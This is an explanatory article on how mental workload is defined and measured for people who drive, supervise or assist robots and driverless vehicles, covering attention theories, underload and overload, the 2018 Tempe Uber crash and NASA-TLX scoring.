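# Mental workload in robot and driverless-vehicle interfaces: how it is measured and why it matters for safety

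## What mental workload is and who carries it

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, given the task's demands and the person's skill and effort. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, at first to find out how much mental work an automated aircraft demanded of its pilot. This history comes from *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review of workload research in human-computer interaction (the NASA-TLX is a rating questionnaire). The same question applies to robots and driverless vehicles, because people still steer, monitor and advise them, and work within reach of them.

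### Five jobs

Someone who drives a robot directly, such as a tracked machine inside a damaged building, sees the surroundings through its cameras. She has to judge distances from a flat and often narrow picture, choose a path, and keep moving the controls while allowing for any delay before the robot responds.

A person who supervises several robots rarely steers them with a joystick, because the robots navigate on their own. Much of the difficulty is knowing where to look while scanning maps, status lights and video for a robot that has stalled or is about to. The supervisor then decides which robot needs help first, gives it a new goal and moves on.

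In a car that drives itself under certain conditions, the driver may have almost nothing to do for an hour. Then the car issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. The driver suddenly has to check what is around the car, work out why it issued the request, choose between braking and steering, and get hands and feet to the controls.

A remote assistant works in an operations room, perhaps in another city, and helps driverless vehicles without driving them. When a vehicle encounters a situation it cannot resolve, such as a lorry parked across its lane, the assistant looks at the camera views, decides whether the vehicle may cross the centre line to get past, and sends the decision to the vehicle.

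The last job is factory work beside a collaborative robot, or cobot, which shares a workspace with people. The worker has to see where the arm is, anticipate its next move, decide when it is safe to reach in, and fit the parts in the right order at a pace the robot partly sets. Assembly was the task in 13 of the 25 studies covered by the systematic review *Capturing Mental Workload Through Physiological Sensors in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2025). According to the same review, the international safety standards for these robots limit force, speed and proximity to people but do not cover mental load.

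For road vehicles, the level of automation largely settles which job a person has. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard known as J3016, defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). Three of them matter here:

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and may have to act at once.
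- At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, the driver may get at least a few seconds to prepare after the request.
- A Level 4 vehicle never depends on a driver to rescue it. Within its intended operating conditions it must handle the problem itself, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains.

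The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is a little less sharp than this. When SAE International announced the 2021 revision, it allowed for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to the people inside the vehicle at Level 4.

The revision also distinguished remote assistance, in which a person gives the vehicle information or advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates it. Remote driving is therefore much closer to driving a robot than to remote assistance.

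### Demand, effort and performance

Definitions of mental workload draw on what the task demands, how much effort the person puts in, and how well the person performs. Suppose an expert and a novice drive the same robot through the same doorway, with the same camera view and delay, and neither touches the frame. The demand and their performance are identical, but the novice puts in more effort. The expert can chat to a colleague while driving, whereas the novice could not answer a simple question. If someone stepped into the doorway, only the expert would have capacity left to deal with it.

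Researchers disagree about how to define mental workload. Some of the definitions that Babaei and colleagues sorted refer only to the demands on the operator, and others to the effort an operator spends relative to the effort available. A smaller group is based on performance, and the most cited definitions combine all three.

The simplest formula belongs to the performance group. Babaei and colleagues credit it to the psychologist Christopher Wickens:

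workload = time required ÷ time available

In *A Multiple Processing Resource Explanation of the Subjective Dimensions of Operator Workload*, Derrick and Wickens (1984) trace the idea back to a 1975 work by Brown, Stone and Pearce.

Suppose a remote assistant needs 12 seconds to study the camera views and choose an answer, and the vehicle can wait 20 seconds before it starts to block a junction. The ratio of time needed to time available is 12/20, or 0.6. For a trainee who needs 18 seconds, the ratio is 0.9. If a second vehicle sends an identical request at the same time, the experienced assistant needs 24 seconds but still has only 20, so the ratio rises to 1.2 and one vehicle gets its answer too late. On a quiet night with one such request an hour, the ratio over the hour is 12/3,600, or about 0.003. National Academies Press' *Measurement of Workload*, an appendix about soldiers' tasks,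 calls any ratio above 1 overload and a ratio very far below 1 underload.

The same appendix describes where the formula breaks down. Skilled people do several things in parallel, so a task that overlaps another can seem to take no time. A soldier on long surveillance duty, who does nothing visible for hours, may find the work a strain even though the ratio is close to zero. The formula also counts 12 seconds of glancing at a map the same as 12 seconds of hard judgement. It is much more useful for working out how many assistants a fleet needs than for describing how demanding an assistant finds the work.

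Mental workload has no generally accepted definition. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, screened the first 1,000 Google Scholar results for each of two search terms, followed up the references, and found 68 definitions. The disagreement is less severe than it looks, because several of the definitions compare the same two quantities, the resources a person has and the resources a task needs, and differ only in whether they subtract one from the other or divide. Longo and colleagues propose a replacement of more than fifty words that covers capacity, time, environment, personal characteristics, effort and attention, which is probably too much for anyone to measure at once.

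Definitions of workload disagree on one point that does matter for safety, which is whether workload can exceed a person's capacity. Cain, in *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature*, quotes a 1979 definition by Curry and colleagues under which workload is effort relative to capacity and can never exceed 1. By that definition, the assistant with two simultaneous requests is already at 1, and a third request changes nothing because nobody can exert more effort than they have. By the time ratio, the third request raises the load from 1.2 to 1.8. Two studies that both report "workload" can therefore differ on whether the worst moments show up at all.

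### Cognitive load, situation awareness, fatigue and stress

Engineering papers often use "cognitive load" as a synonym for mental workload. The term comes from research on learning, where it means the burden that the material being learned places on working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it. Cognitive load theory divides that burden into three parts, which Longo and colleagues describe as intrinsic load (from the task itself), extraneous load (from how it is presented) and germane load (the effort of turning the material into lasting knowledge). Mental workload can be high even when there is almost nothing to learn. An experienced remote driver who steers a van through roadworks in heavy rain is working near her limit, but her germane load is close to zero.

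Babaei and colleagues object to treating "mental workload" and "cognitive load" as synonyms. *Modeling Cognitive Load as a Self-Supervised Brain Rate* openly treats them as synonyms because its author knows of no clear evidence that formally separates them. There is some justification for this when describing a single moment at a screen, since both terms then refer to pressure on the same limited capacity. There is less justification over weeks of training, because lessons are meant to make trainees spend effort, whereas control panels are usually meant to save it.

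Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around the machine, what it means and what will happen next. It can be poor even when workload is low. A driver who watches a film in a Level 3 car uses hardly any mental capacity on driving and does not know what the traffic is doing. A driver on a busy slip road may be fully occupied and still know where every nearby car is. A low workload score therefore does not show that a driver is ready to take over.

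Fatigue builds up over time, whereas workload can jump within seconds. A rested supervisor who faces three stalled robots at the start of a shift has a high workload but no fatigue. At five in the morning, in front of a quiet screen, the same person may be tired but have a low workload. Prasetyo and Iridiastadi (2025), in *Mental Workload*, also describe a loop in which prolonged load tires people and tiredness in turn affects their workload.

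Too little work can also tire people. In *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) distinguish active fatigue, which may follow overload, from passive fatigue, which may follow monotony. They also interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy company, who described sudden changes from calm to high pressure as especially exhausting. This is a small sample from one company, but waiting drivers and remote assistants face the same kind of change.

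Stress, in the everyday sense, is the feeling of being under threat or pressure. A new employee fastening easy screws beside a fast-moring robot arm may be frightened even though the task requires little mental effort. The fear itself can take up some attention. A skilled operator solving a difficult routing problem may have a high mental workload but feel calm.

The standard ISO 10075-1 uses "mental stress" for all the outside influences that affect a person mentally, and "mental strain" for their immediate effect on that person. Rey-Becerra and colleagues point out that two people under identical stress, in this sense, can experience different strain. A report that follows ordinary usage may instead use "stress" for the effect on the person.

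### One pool of attention or several

All these definitions assume that capacity is limited. They don't specify whether a person has one general supply or several separate ones. The answer affects how an engineer should send information to a busy operator.

Early theories described attention as a bottleneck that lets one thing through at a time. In a 1973 book, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed a single pool of mental effort that people can divide among tasks in varying amounts. Two tasks interfere when their combined demand exceeds the pool. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, credits the book with inspiring his own work. He recalls that Kahneman acknowledged in the final chapter that total demand alone could not explain some conflicts between tasks, which Kahneman called structural interference.

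A colleague may need to warn an operator who is watching live video from a robot, either by speaking over the radio or by sending a text message to a second screen. If the two warnings take equal effort to understand, a strict single-pool theory predicts that they will interfere equally with watching the video. Most people would expect the text to interfere more, if only because nobody can look at two screens at once.

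Wickens's multiple resource theory explains the difference by dividing capacity along four dimensions. Perceiving and thinking share resources that are different from those used to choose and carry out an action. Spatial and verbal material also use different resources, as do hearing and sight. Within sight, focal vision, which we use to pick out detail and read text, is separate from ambient vision, which we use to sense orientation and movement across the whole visual field.

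Wickens also gives a simple way to score a pair of tasks. Each task gets 0 points for demand if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and the pair gets another point for every dimension on which the tasks need the same resource. The total runs from 0 to 8. With two easy tasks, the operator's case comes out like this:

| | Video and radio speech | Video and text message |
|---|---|---|
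| Demand of the two tasks | 2 | 2 |
| Same stage (perceiving and thinking) | 1 | 1 |
| Same code (spatial or verbal) | 0 | 0 |
| Same sense | 0 | 1 |
| Same visual channel (focal) | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted interference | 3 | 5 |

A single-pool theory includes only the first row, where the options tie. The radio does better on the full score, but listening still interferes with watching because both use perceptual resources. The radio's advantage shrinks if the operator is reading a report instead of watching video, since speech and text both need verbal resources.

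Some experimental evidence supports the theory. Derrick and Wickens found that people performed better when they combined two different tasks that used separate resources than when they combined two identical ones. In a later driving-simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, people drove on roads of three difficulty levels while doing a second task presented through sound, a head-up display or a lower screen. A version of the scoring method accounted for 98% of the variance in how much the second task disturbed responses to unexpected hazards, and 92% for the second task itself. Those figures come from only nine combinations of road and display, and a close fit is easier to get with so few data points.

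The method was poor at predicting lane keeping. Wickens attributes this partly to that version leaving out ambient vision, which lets a driver glance down and still hold the lane, and partly to the drivers putting steering ahead of everything else. Counting shared resources cannot by itself predict which task a person will choose to neglect.

Wickens distinguishes this theory from workload. While an operator has spare capacity, it matters little which resources two tasks share. Once the combined tasks exceed capacity, the theory helps predict how badly performance will fall. Even then, it ranks designs against each other and does not establish whether any of them is acceptable. In 2008 Wickens listed the lack of a single scale for marking the "red line" between spare capacity and overload as an unsolved problem. This lack contributes to the wider dispute over whether workload is one thing.

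Researchers can't directly observe how much of a person's mental capacity is in use, so they infer it from three kinds of measurement. With rating scales, people rate how demanding the work felt, usually after they have finished. Performance measures record how well people do the main job, or a small extra task that they must do with whatever capacity the main job leaves. Physiological measures track bodily signals that tend to change with mental effort, such as heart rhythm, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain.

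## How too much and too little load lead to error

Overload and underload can cause the same mistake, such as seeing a pedestrian too late, but for different reasons. An overloaded operator has more to attend to than she can manage, while an underloaded operator could easily manage the task, but her attention has wandered or, according to one theory, she has less attention available than before.

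### Overload

Suppose the remote assistant in the earlier example, who needs 12 seconds to answer a request from a driverless vehicle, starts to receive one every 10 seconds. The requests all come as camera views, so they compete for the same resource.

Then her attention narrows. Young and Stanton note in *Attention and automation*, a review of attention research, that excessive load can make people sample information more narrowly or less efficiently. The assistant might look only at the front camera, which usually shows the problem, and miss a cyclist at the side.

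Meanwhile, six requests arrive each minute and she answers five, so after ten minutes ten vehicles are waiting, and the last will wait two minutes for an answer. Babaei and colleagues describe the bottleneck theory of attention, in which people neglect a task that arrives while another occupies their attention. An on-screen list can keep her from forgetting a request, but it can't shorten the wait. Remote staff for driverless taxis faced this kind of backlog during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

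If she cuts each answer by three seconds, to 9, the queue shrinks. She would probably save the time by skipping a second look at the side camera, since skipping it usually has no consequences. According to Young and Stanton, skilled operators adjust their strategy in ways like this when demands begin to exceed their capacity, and if they don't, their performance gets worse. The shortcut looks like an improvement in the operations room's statistics, because response times fall and every vehicle gets an answer. The harm appears only when a second look would have revealed something, which may be weeks later.

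### Underload

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied radar operators, who watched for signals that rarely came. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, reports that in studies of this kind, people got worse at detecting signals, mostly during the first 15 minutes, and then their performance levelled off. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It is most likely when the watch is long, the task demands little and events are rare.

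A partly automated car on a motorway meets all of these conditions. McWilliams and Ward cite an on-road analysis in which drivers had to interact with the car only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two to four hours at 65 miles an hour.

Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, summarise two experiments in which drivers' performance declined over time under automation. In one, by Greenlee and colleagues, people in a simulator pressed a button when a stopped vehicle was a hazard, but not when it had stopped safely. Manual drivers did as well at the end as at the beginning, but drivers using automation became worse at telling the two apart and raised more false alarms. The other, by Biondi and colleagues, used a detection response task, in which people press a button whenever a light, buzz or tone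 occurs. Performance declined more steeply over time when the automation was on.

As vigilance falls, the mind wanders. McWilliams and Ward suggest that people may turn to their own thoughts partly to ward off boredom. Drivers report more mind wandering after automated drives than after manual ones, although these reports are imperfect because people may not notice when their minds wander.

Drivers also look at the road less when automation is driving. In a study by Morando and colleagues, which Jalal Eddine and colleagues also describe, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time with automation. A driver who looks away may miss a van pulling alongside, and her picture of the traffic goes out of date. This is part of what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Automation has taken her out of active control, so she has to rebuild the picture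 that a manual driver would have maintained before she can act. Young and Stanton regard fatigue, poor vigilance and misplaced trust as symptoms of being out of the loop.

Drivers who have to take over from automation may react slowly or fail to regain control. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* mentions slow reactions to takeover requests, poorer situation awareness and inadequate mental models among the reported problems. In *Automotive automation*, Young and Stanton (1997) reported early simulator results in which a significant proportion of drivers could not effectively regain control after the automation failed. The automation had also reduced the drivers' workload, which is puzzling if drivers need spare capacity in an emergency.

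### Does attention itself shrink?

Young and Stanton's malleable attentional resources theory holds that attentional capacity shrinks when demand is low, so a driver with little to do may not have enough left for an emergency. Suppose a manual driver has a capacity of 100 units and uses 60. She can handle an emergency that needs 90. If automation cuts the demand to 20 units and her capacity shrinks to 70, she can no longer handle the same emergency. These units are invented, since nobody can measure capacity so directly.

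The experiments behind the theory compared four levels of automation in a driving simulator, from manual driving to automatic control of both speed and steering. Drivers also worked on a secondary task whenever driving left them time, and an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at it. The researchers then compared the number of correct answers with the looking time.

A driver might give 20 correct answers on a secondary task in 40 seconds of looking at it during a manual drive, and 30 in 90 seconds with the automation on. The higher total suggests that driving took up less of her capacity, but the drop from one answer every two seconds to one every three suggests that her total capacity was also smaller. In the experiments, workload and estimated capacity tended to fall together at different levels of driving skill. In a later chapter, Young and Stanton plotted the change over time and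 found a significant loss of capacity within the first minute of underload, which surprised them because they had expected a lag.

The measure is the weak point, because a driver with nothing else to do has no reason to hurry and may look at each item for longer. That would lower her rate within a minute without any change in her capacity.

There are several rival explanations for the decline in detection. Passive fatigue from monotony probably builds up too slowly to explain a change in the first minute, but it could explain why detection keeps getting worse for a quarter of an hour. Boredom could leave the driver's mental capacity intact but divert it from the task. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* describes a related hypothesis in which too little work lowers the driver's arousal. Other researchers think that watching for rare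 events is hard work, and *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* includes the need to maintain a high workload among the proposed causes of the vigilance decrement. The driving studies do little to settle this. Of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward tabulate, nine discuss neither passive fatigue nor mind wandering as a cause.

Another possibility is that drivers are being fairly sensible. If *p* is the chance that the machine fails while the driver looks away, *L* is the harm if she misses the failure, and *c* is the cost of keeping watch, then watching is worthwhile when

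*p* × *L* > *c*

A reliable machine makes *p* small, and boredom makes *c* larger. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. On this account, the driver may reason soundly but underestimate *p*, because she bases her estimate on her own short experience with the system.

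Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 volunteers make two ten-minute simulator drives, one manual and one partly automated, past billboards showing familiar brand logos, and then take a surprise memory test. The volunteers were more likely to look at the billboards, and to recognise them later, when the automation was on. The researchers suspect that this shift of attention to the roadside makes drivers worse at supervising the car, but they did not measure takeovers.

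Their result fits rational inattention well, but it doesn't refute the shrinking theory. In the invented example, the manual driver has 40 units to spare and the driver with automation has 50, so the second driver can take in more billboards despite her smaller total capacity. To separate the theories, an experiment would have to measure total capacity without relying on how long people choose to look. The answer would matter to designers because drivers need more to do if their capacity shrinks, but if they are underestimating a rare danger, extra chores may only give them another reason to look away.

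### The inverted-U curve

Performance is supposed to peak at a moderate workload and decline under both underload and overload. Babaei and colleagues found that most publications on workload in human-computer interaction assume this pattern, and they credit De Waard and Brookhuis with arguing in 1996 that there is an optimal level of workload. The idea also suits engineers who want machines to adjust their help to the operator's state. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as a way to keep demands between the two extremes.

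The curve resembles the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908, which is about arousal. Young and Stanton mention a speculative explanation for that law, in which rising arousal increases attentional resources but reduces working memory. In the simplest version, arousal *a* runs from 0 to 1, resources equal *a* and working memory equals 1 − *a*. If a task needs both, performance might be

*a* × (1 − *a*)

which is zero at both ends and highest at *a* = 0.5. This produces a hill, but a hill for arousal. A frightened worker with an easy job has high arousal and low workload, so the argument doesn't carry over automatically.

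Babaei and colleagues raise three further problems. One is that failure can increase the load people feel. A robot operator who clips a doorframe has to back up, check for damage and perhaps explain herself, and then she rates the task as demanding. Because she gives the rating at the end of the task, it cannot show that the error came first, and on the graph her case looks like overload causing an error.

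People also protect their performance by working harder, which strains them, or by lowering their goals. The curve of performance against workload then has a broad, flat top, where performance barely changes as the operator gets closer to the point where it falls. A test that records only whether people completed the task would give the same result for a comfortable operator and a nearly exhausted one. Lowered goals are even harder to spot, because the operator may meet the new goal every time.

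The kind of demand also matters, because tasks that share a resource can cause a failure at a total load that would otherwise be harmless. Babaei and colleagues also cite Howard and colleagues (2020), who found that people adopt different strategies when they get an additional task than when the same task becomes harder, and who argue that the resulting changes in workload ratings are not comparable. If so, the curve's horizontal axis mixes quantities that don't belong on one scale.

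The curve relating workload to performance is still a useful reminder that less work is not always safer. But it is too flexible to explain accidents, because nobody has established how low or high workload must be before performance declines. For example, the Tempe operator had almost nothing to do, which suggests underload, yet the NTSB concluded that her employer had increased the demands on her.

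### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's experimental software was driving the vehicle, a modified Volvo. A 44-year-old operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and from video of the operator:

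| Seconds before impact | Vehicle | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle; software predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
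| 1.2 | Software identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and software starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash.

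Her last glance down before the crash was typical of the trip. In the 31.5 minutes that the vehicle was moving on public roads before the crash, she spent nearly 11 minutes (34%) looking down at the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous loop and the same stretch of road as the crash. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the vehicle's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no such activity. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

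Several design decisions had made her attention unusually important. The software did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new, stationary object even though she was moving. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the force of the impact.

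Uber also kept Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking disabled while its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

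The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency. Until the previous autumn she would have had a colleague beside her, because Uber put two people in each vehicle, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then combined the jobs, saying that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more test vehicles. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB believed the change increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and removed someone who might have spotted the danger or reminded her of her duties.

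The conditions for underload were present, and it may have caused the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the tablet had required nothing from her for the last 19 minutes. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* notes that drivers whose vigilance has declined are likely to turn to activities unrelated to driving.

However, the timing doesn't fit a gradual loss of attention from monotony that evening. She took out her phone and placed it in the console while the vehicle was still in the garage, and the streaming began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the vehicle reached a public road. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. If underload played a part, it was probably because her earlier shifts had taught her to expect an uneventful drive.

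That is closer to rational inattention than to shrinking capacity. The NTSB calls it "automation complacency", meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. Seventy-three successful trips are weak evidence of safety because, by a common statistical rule of thumb, zero failures in 73 independent trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 3/73, or 4% per trip.

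The phone is the more direct explanation. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, because she was visually distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. A fully alert person watching a television show would also have missed the pedestrian, and by the time the operator looked up, no one could have stopped in time. McWilliams and Ward excluded studies in which drivers did secondary tasks, so the decrements they describe arise without a phone.

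The company had reason to expect phone use. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number may have been much higher, because managers usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation. A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. The NTSB listed the company's ineffective oversight, poor risk assessment and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

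The evidence supports underload as a background condition, phone use as the immediate cause, and weak oversight as the reason the phone use could continue. It can't establish how much each one mattered, because nobody knows how this operator behaved when she drove manually or had a colleague beside her. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put a second person back in the vehicle and installed a camera system that alerts operators and sends a report to a supervisor when they look away from the road for several seconds. Both measures would help whether the problem was boredom, complacency or rule-breaking.

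## Asking the operator: rating scales

Researchers usually measure how demanding a task felt with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate the task on six scales. It began in the 1980s as a tool for studying pilots and is now routine in robotics too. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people rated two ways of drilling with a robot. Their average workload score was 61.7 when they controlled the robot remotely and 32.9 when it did part of the work by itself.

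### Six scales and fifteen choices

People mean different things by "workload". One operator may be thinking of time pressure and another of how hard she tried, so a single overall rating can't show where the load came from. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland looked for the main ingredients of workload using 16 experiments in which people had rated ten related factors. The tasks ranged from simple mental and manual ones to simulated flights. They dropped fatigue, which people seemed to regard as separate from workload, and stress, which rose and fell with almost every other factor. They also merged mental and physical effort into one scale, a decision they admitted was arbitrary.

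To test the result, they had six men do 13 tasks. The six scales together accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance in the men's ratings of overall workload, depending on the type of task, so the scales cover most of what those six men meant by workload. The test doesn't show whether the ratings were accurate, because the same men supplied both sets and there is no objective workload to check them against.

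After a task, the operator rates each scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. She then goes through every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times she picks a scale becomes its weight, from 0 to 5. Suppose a remote operator has just spent an hour answering requests from driverless vans:

| Scale | Question, in short | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
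|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching did it take? | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it take? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 70 | 3 | 210 |
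| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed did you feel? | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | | 310 | 15 | 990 |

Her weighted score is 990/15, or 66. Many researchers skip the 15 choices and take the plain average of the six ratings, which they call Raw TLX. Her raw score is 310/6, or 51.7.

Both scores use the same six ratings of the same hour, so the 14-point gap comes from how the ratings were combined, not from a difference in how hard she worked. Physical demand accounts for more than half of the gap. She hardly moved, so she rated it 10, which lowers the raw average but doesn't affect the weighted score because its weight is 0. The plain average of the other five scales is 60. The last 6 points arise because she gave the biggest weights to the scales she had rated highest.

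Weighting can also lower the score, when a heavy weight falls on a low rating. In one of Hart and Staveland's tracking tasks, people named physical demand as the main source of workload but rated it at only 26. A raw score of 52 from one control room and a weighted score of 66 from another could come from identical jobs, but a reader can't tell without knowing which version each team used.

### Whether the weights are worth the trouble

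The evidence for the weights is thin. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the two versions. Raw TLX was more sensitive in some, less in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Babaei and colleagues cite a 1991 analysis by Nygren, who found that the main benefit credited to the weights, smaller differences between raters, came from averaging several scales. They regard Raw TLX as the recommended version. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) defends the full procedure because the weighted and unweighted averages can differ greatly in specific cases, as they do for the remote operator.

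The weights also reflect an operator's priorities only crudely. No scale can win more than five of the 15 comparisons, so none can receive more than a third of the total weight. An operator who feels that time pressure was the whole problem cannot express that in the weights. If her choices are consistent, her weights must be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however much or little the scales differ in importance to her.

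Researchers disagree on when to collect the weights. Hart and Staveland first used weights based on each person's general idea of workload, and found that these made ratings more alike across people but did little to make the scores more sensitive. They therefore proposed asking people what had mattered in the particular task. Hart's later survey, however, describes people choosing the weights at the start of a study, according to their personal definition of workload. The timing changes what the weights reflect, from the operator's idea of workload before the task to what made the task hard afterwards.

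Some people may not think about the choices for long. Hart and Staveland allowed up to two minutes for the weights and less than a minute for the ratings. In a recent flight-simulator experiment, *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload*, participants gave all six ratings and made all 15 choices in about 30 seconds, or roughly 1.4 seconds per answer. Raw TLX is good enough for most comparisons of two interfaces, as long as the researchers report using it.

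### Known faults

A rating given after a task is a single score for a load that rises and falls. Suppose a remote assistant's load is 20 for 50 minutes and 90 for the other ten. Her average over the hour is 31.7. A colleague with a constant load of 31.7 has the same average, but only the first assistant came close to her limit. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that separates the load at each moment, its peak, its average and its accumulated total. An engineer who wants to prevent overload needs to know the peak, but a rating after the task probably reflects all four in unknown proportions.

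The rating also depends on memory. Hart and Staveland point out that people can report directly only on their most recent experience. The assistant's ten bad minutes may therefore affect the rating more if they come at the end of the hour than at the beginning. Hart adds that a very different task just beforehand can affect a rating, and that people adjust how they use the scale to fit the tasks they have met in the session. She recommends giving operators examples of easy and hard tasks first.

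Equal steps on the scale don't represent equal changes in workload. Babaei and colleagues cite work by Estes showing that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload increases, so a move from 3 to 4 reflects a different amount of extra work than a move from 4 to 5. The construction-robot paper describes its result as a 46.7% reduction. The scores did fall by that much, but it doesn't follow that the workload of drilling did. Hart and Staveland said from the start that their numbers were not a ratio scale, on which 60 would be twice 30, and that even the intervals might not be equal.

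Unequal steps between ratings can change which design looks easier. Suppose two people rate design A at 30 and 70, and two others rate design B at 45 and 45. Design B looks easier, with an average of 45 against 50. But if ratings of 30, 45 and 70 correspond to true loads of 35, 48 and 60, design A averages 47.5 and design B 48, so design A is easier. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* examines this problem and whether either way of combining the six ratings is legitimate. Babaei and colleagues recommend statistical methods that rely on the order of the ratings, not the distances between them.

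A high number on the performance scale means that the operator did badly, while on the other five scales it means more of what is being rated. An operator who did well but mistakenly marks 90 instead of 10 adds 13 points to her raw score. Hart and Staveland recognized that operators could make this mistake, especially when an interviewer reads the questions aloud and they answer with numbers.

The total also includes physical work. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), people did a physical task with a robot under four divisions of labour. Physical demand differed most between the divisions, while mental demand did not differ significantly. In an experiment like this, readers could easily mistake a lower total for lower mental workload. The separate scales also showed that one division was much more frustrating than the other three, which an average could have hidden.

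### Typical scores and the missing threshold

A score of 51.7 means little without something to compare it with. Grier's *How High is High?* collected 1,173 scores from 237 papers, and Babaei and colleagues report that they ranged from 6.21 to 88.5. In two of the samples people only waited, yet their scores still averaged 12.0 and 14.8, so zero is not a realistic minimum. Morten Hertzum's review of 556 papers found that scores were spread evenly around an average of 42, but varied with the field, the technology, the region and whether the study took place in a laboratory.

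Workload ratings differ greatly by type of work. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020) quote Grier's figures for monitoring and driving in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*. In a separate review of healthcare studies, Hertzum (2021) found a gap of more than 20 points between nurses and physicians.

| Task or group | Typical score | Middle half of scores |
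|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tasks | 52.24 | 39.97 to 62.63 |
| Driving a car | 41.52 | 28.05 to 51.73 |
| Nurses | 63 | not given |
| Physicians | 40 | not given |

The remote operator's raw score of 51.7 is ordinary for monitoring but higher than about three-quarters of the scores for driving, and her job involves some of each. The reference values can show whether a result is unusual only after someone decides which kind of job to compare it with. An average for existing jobs also doesn't show whether those jobs are safe.

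No one has found a point on the scale at which workload becomes too high. Hart wrote in 2006 that a useful "redline" for different tasks was still a long way off. Some researchers have drawn their own:

- *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot* uses fixed bands, in which 30 to 49 is "rather high" and 50 to 79 is "high".
- *From construction machines to remote construction robots*, about a remotely controlled crane, treats anything above 50 as high.
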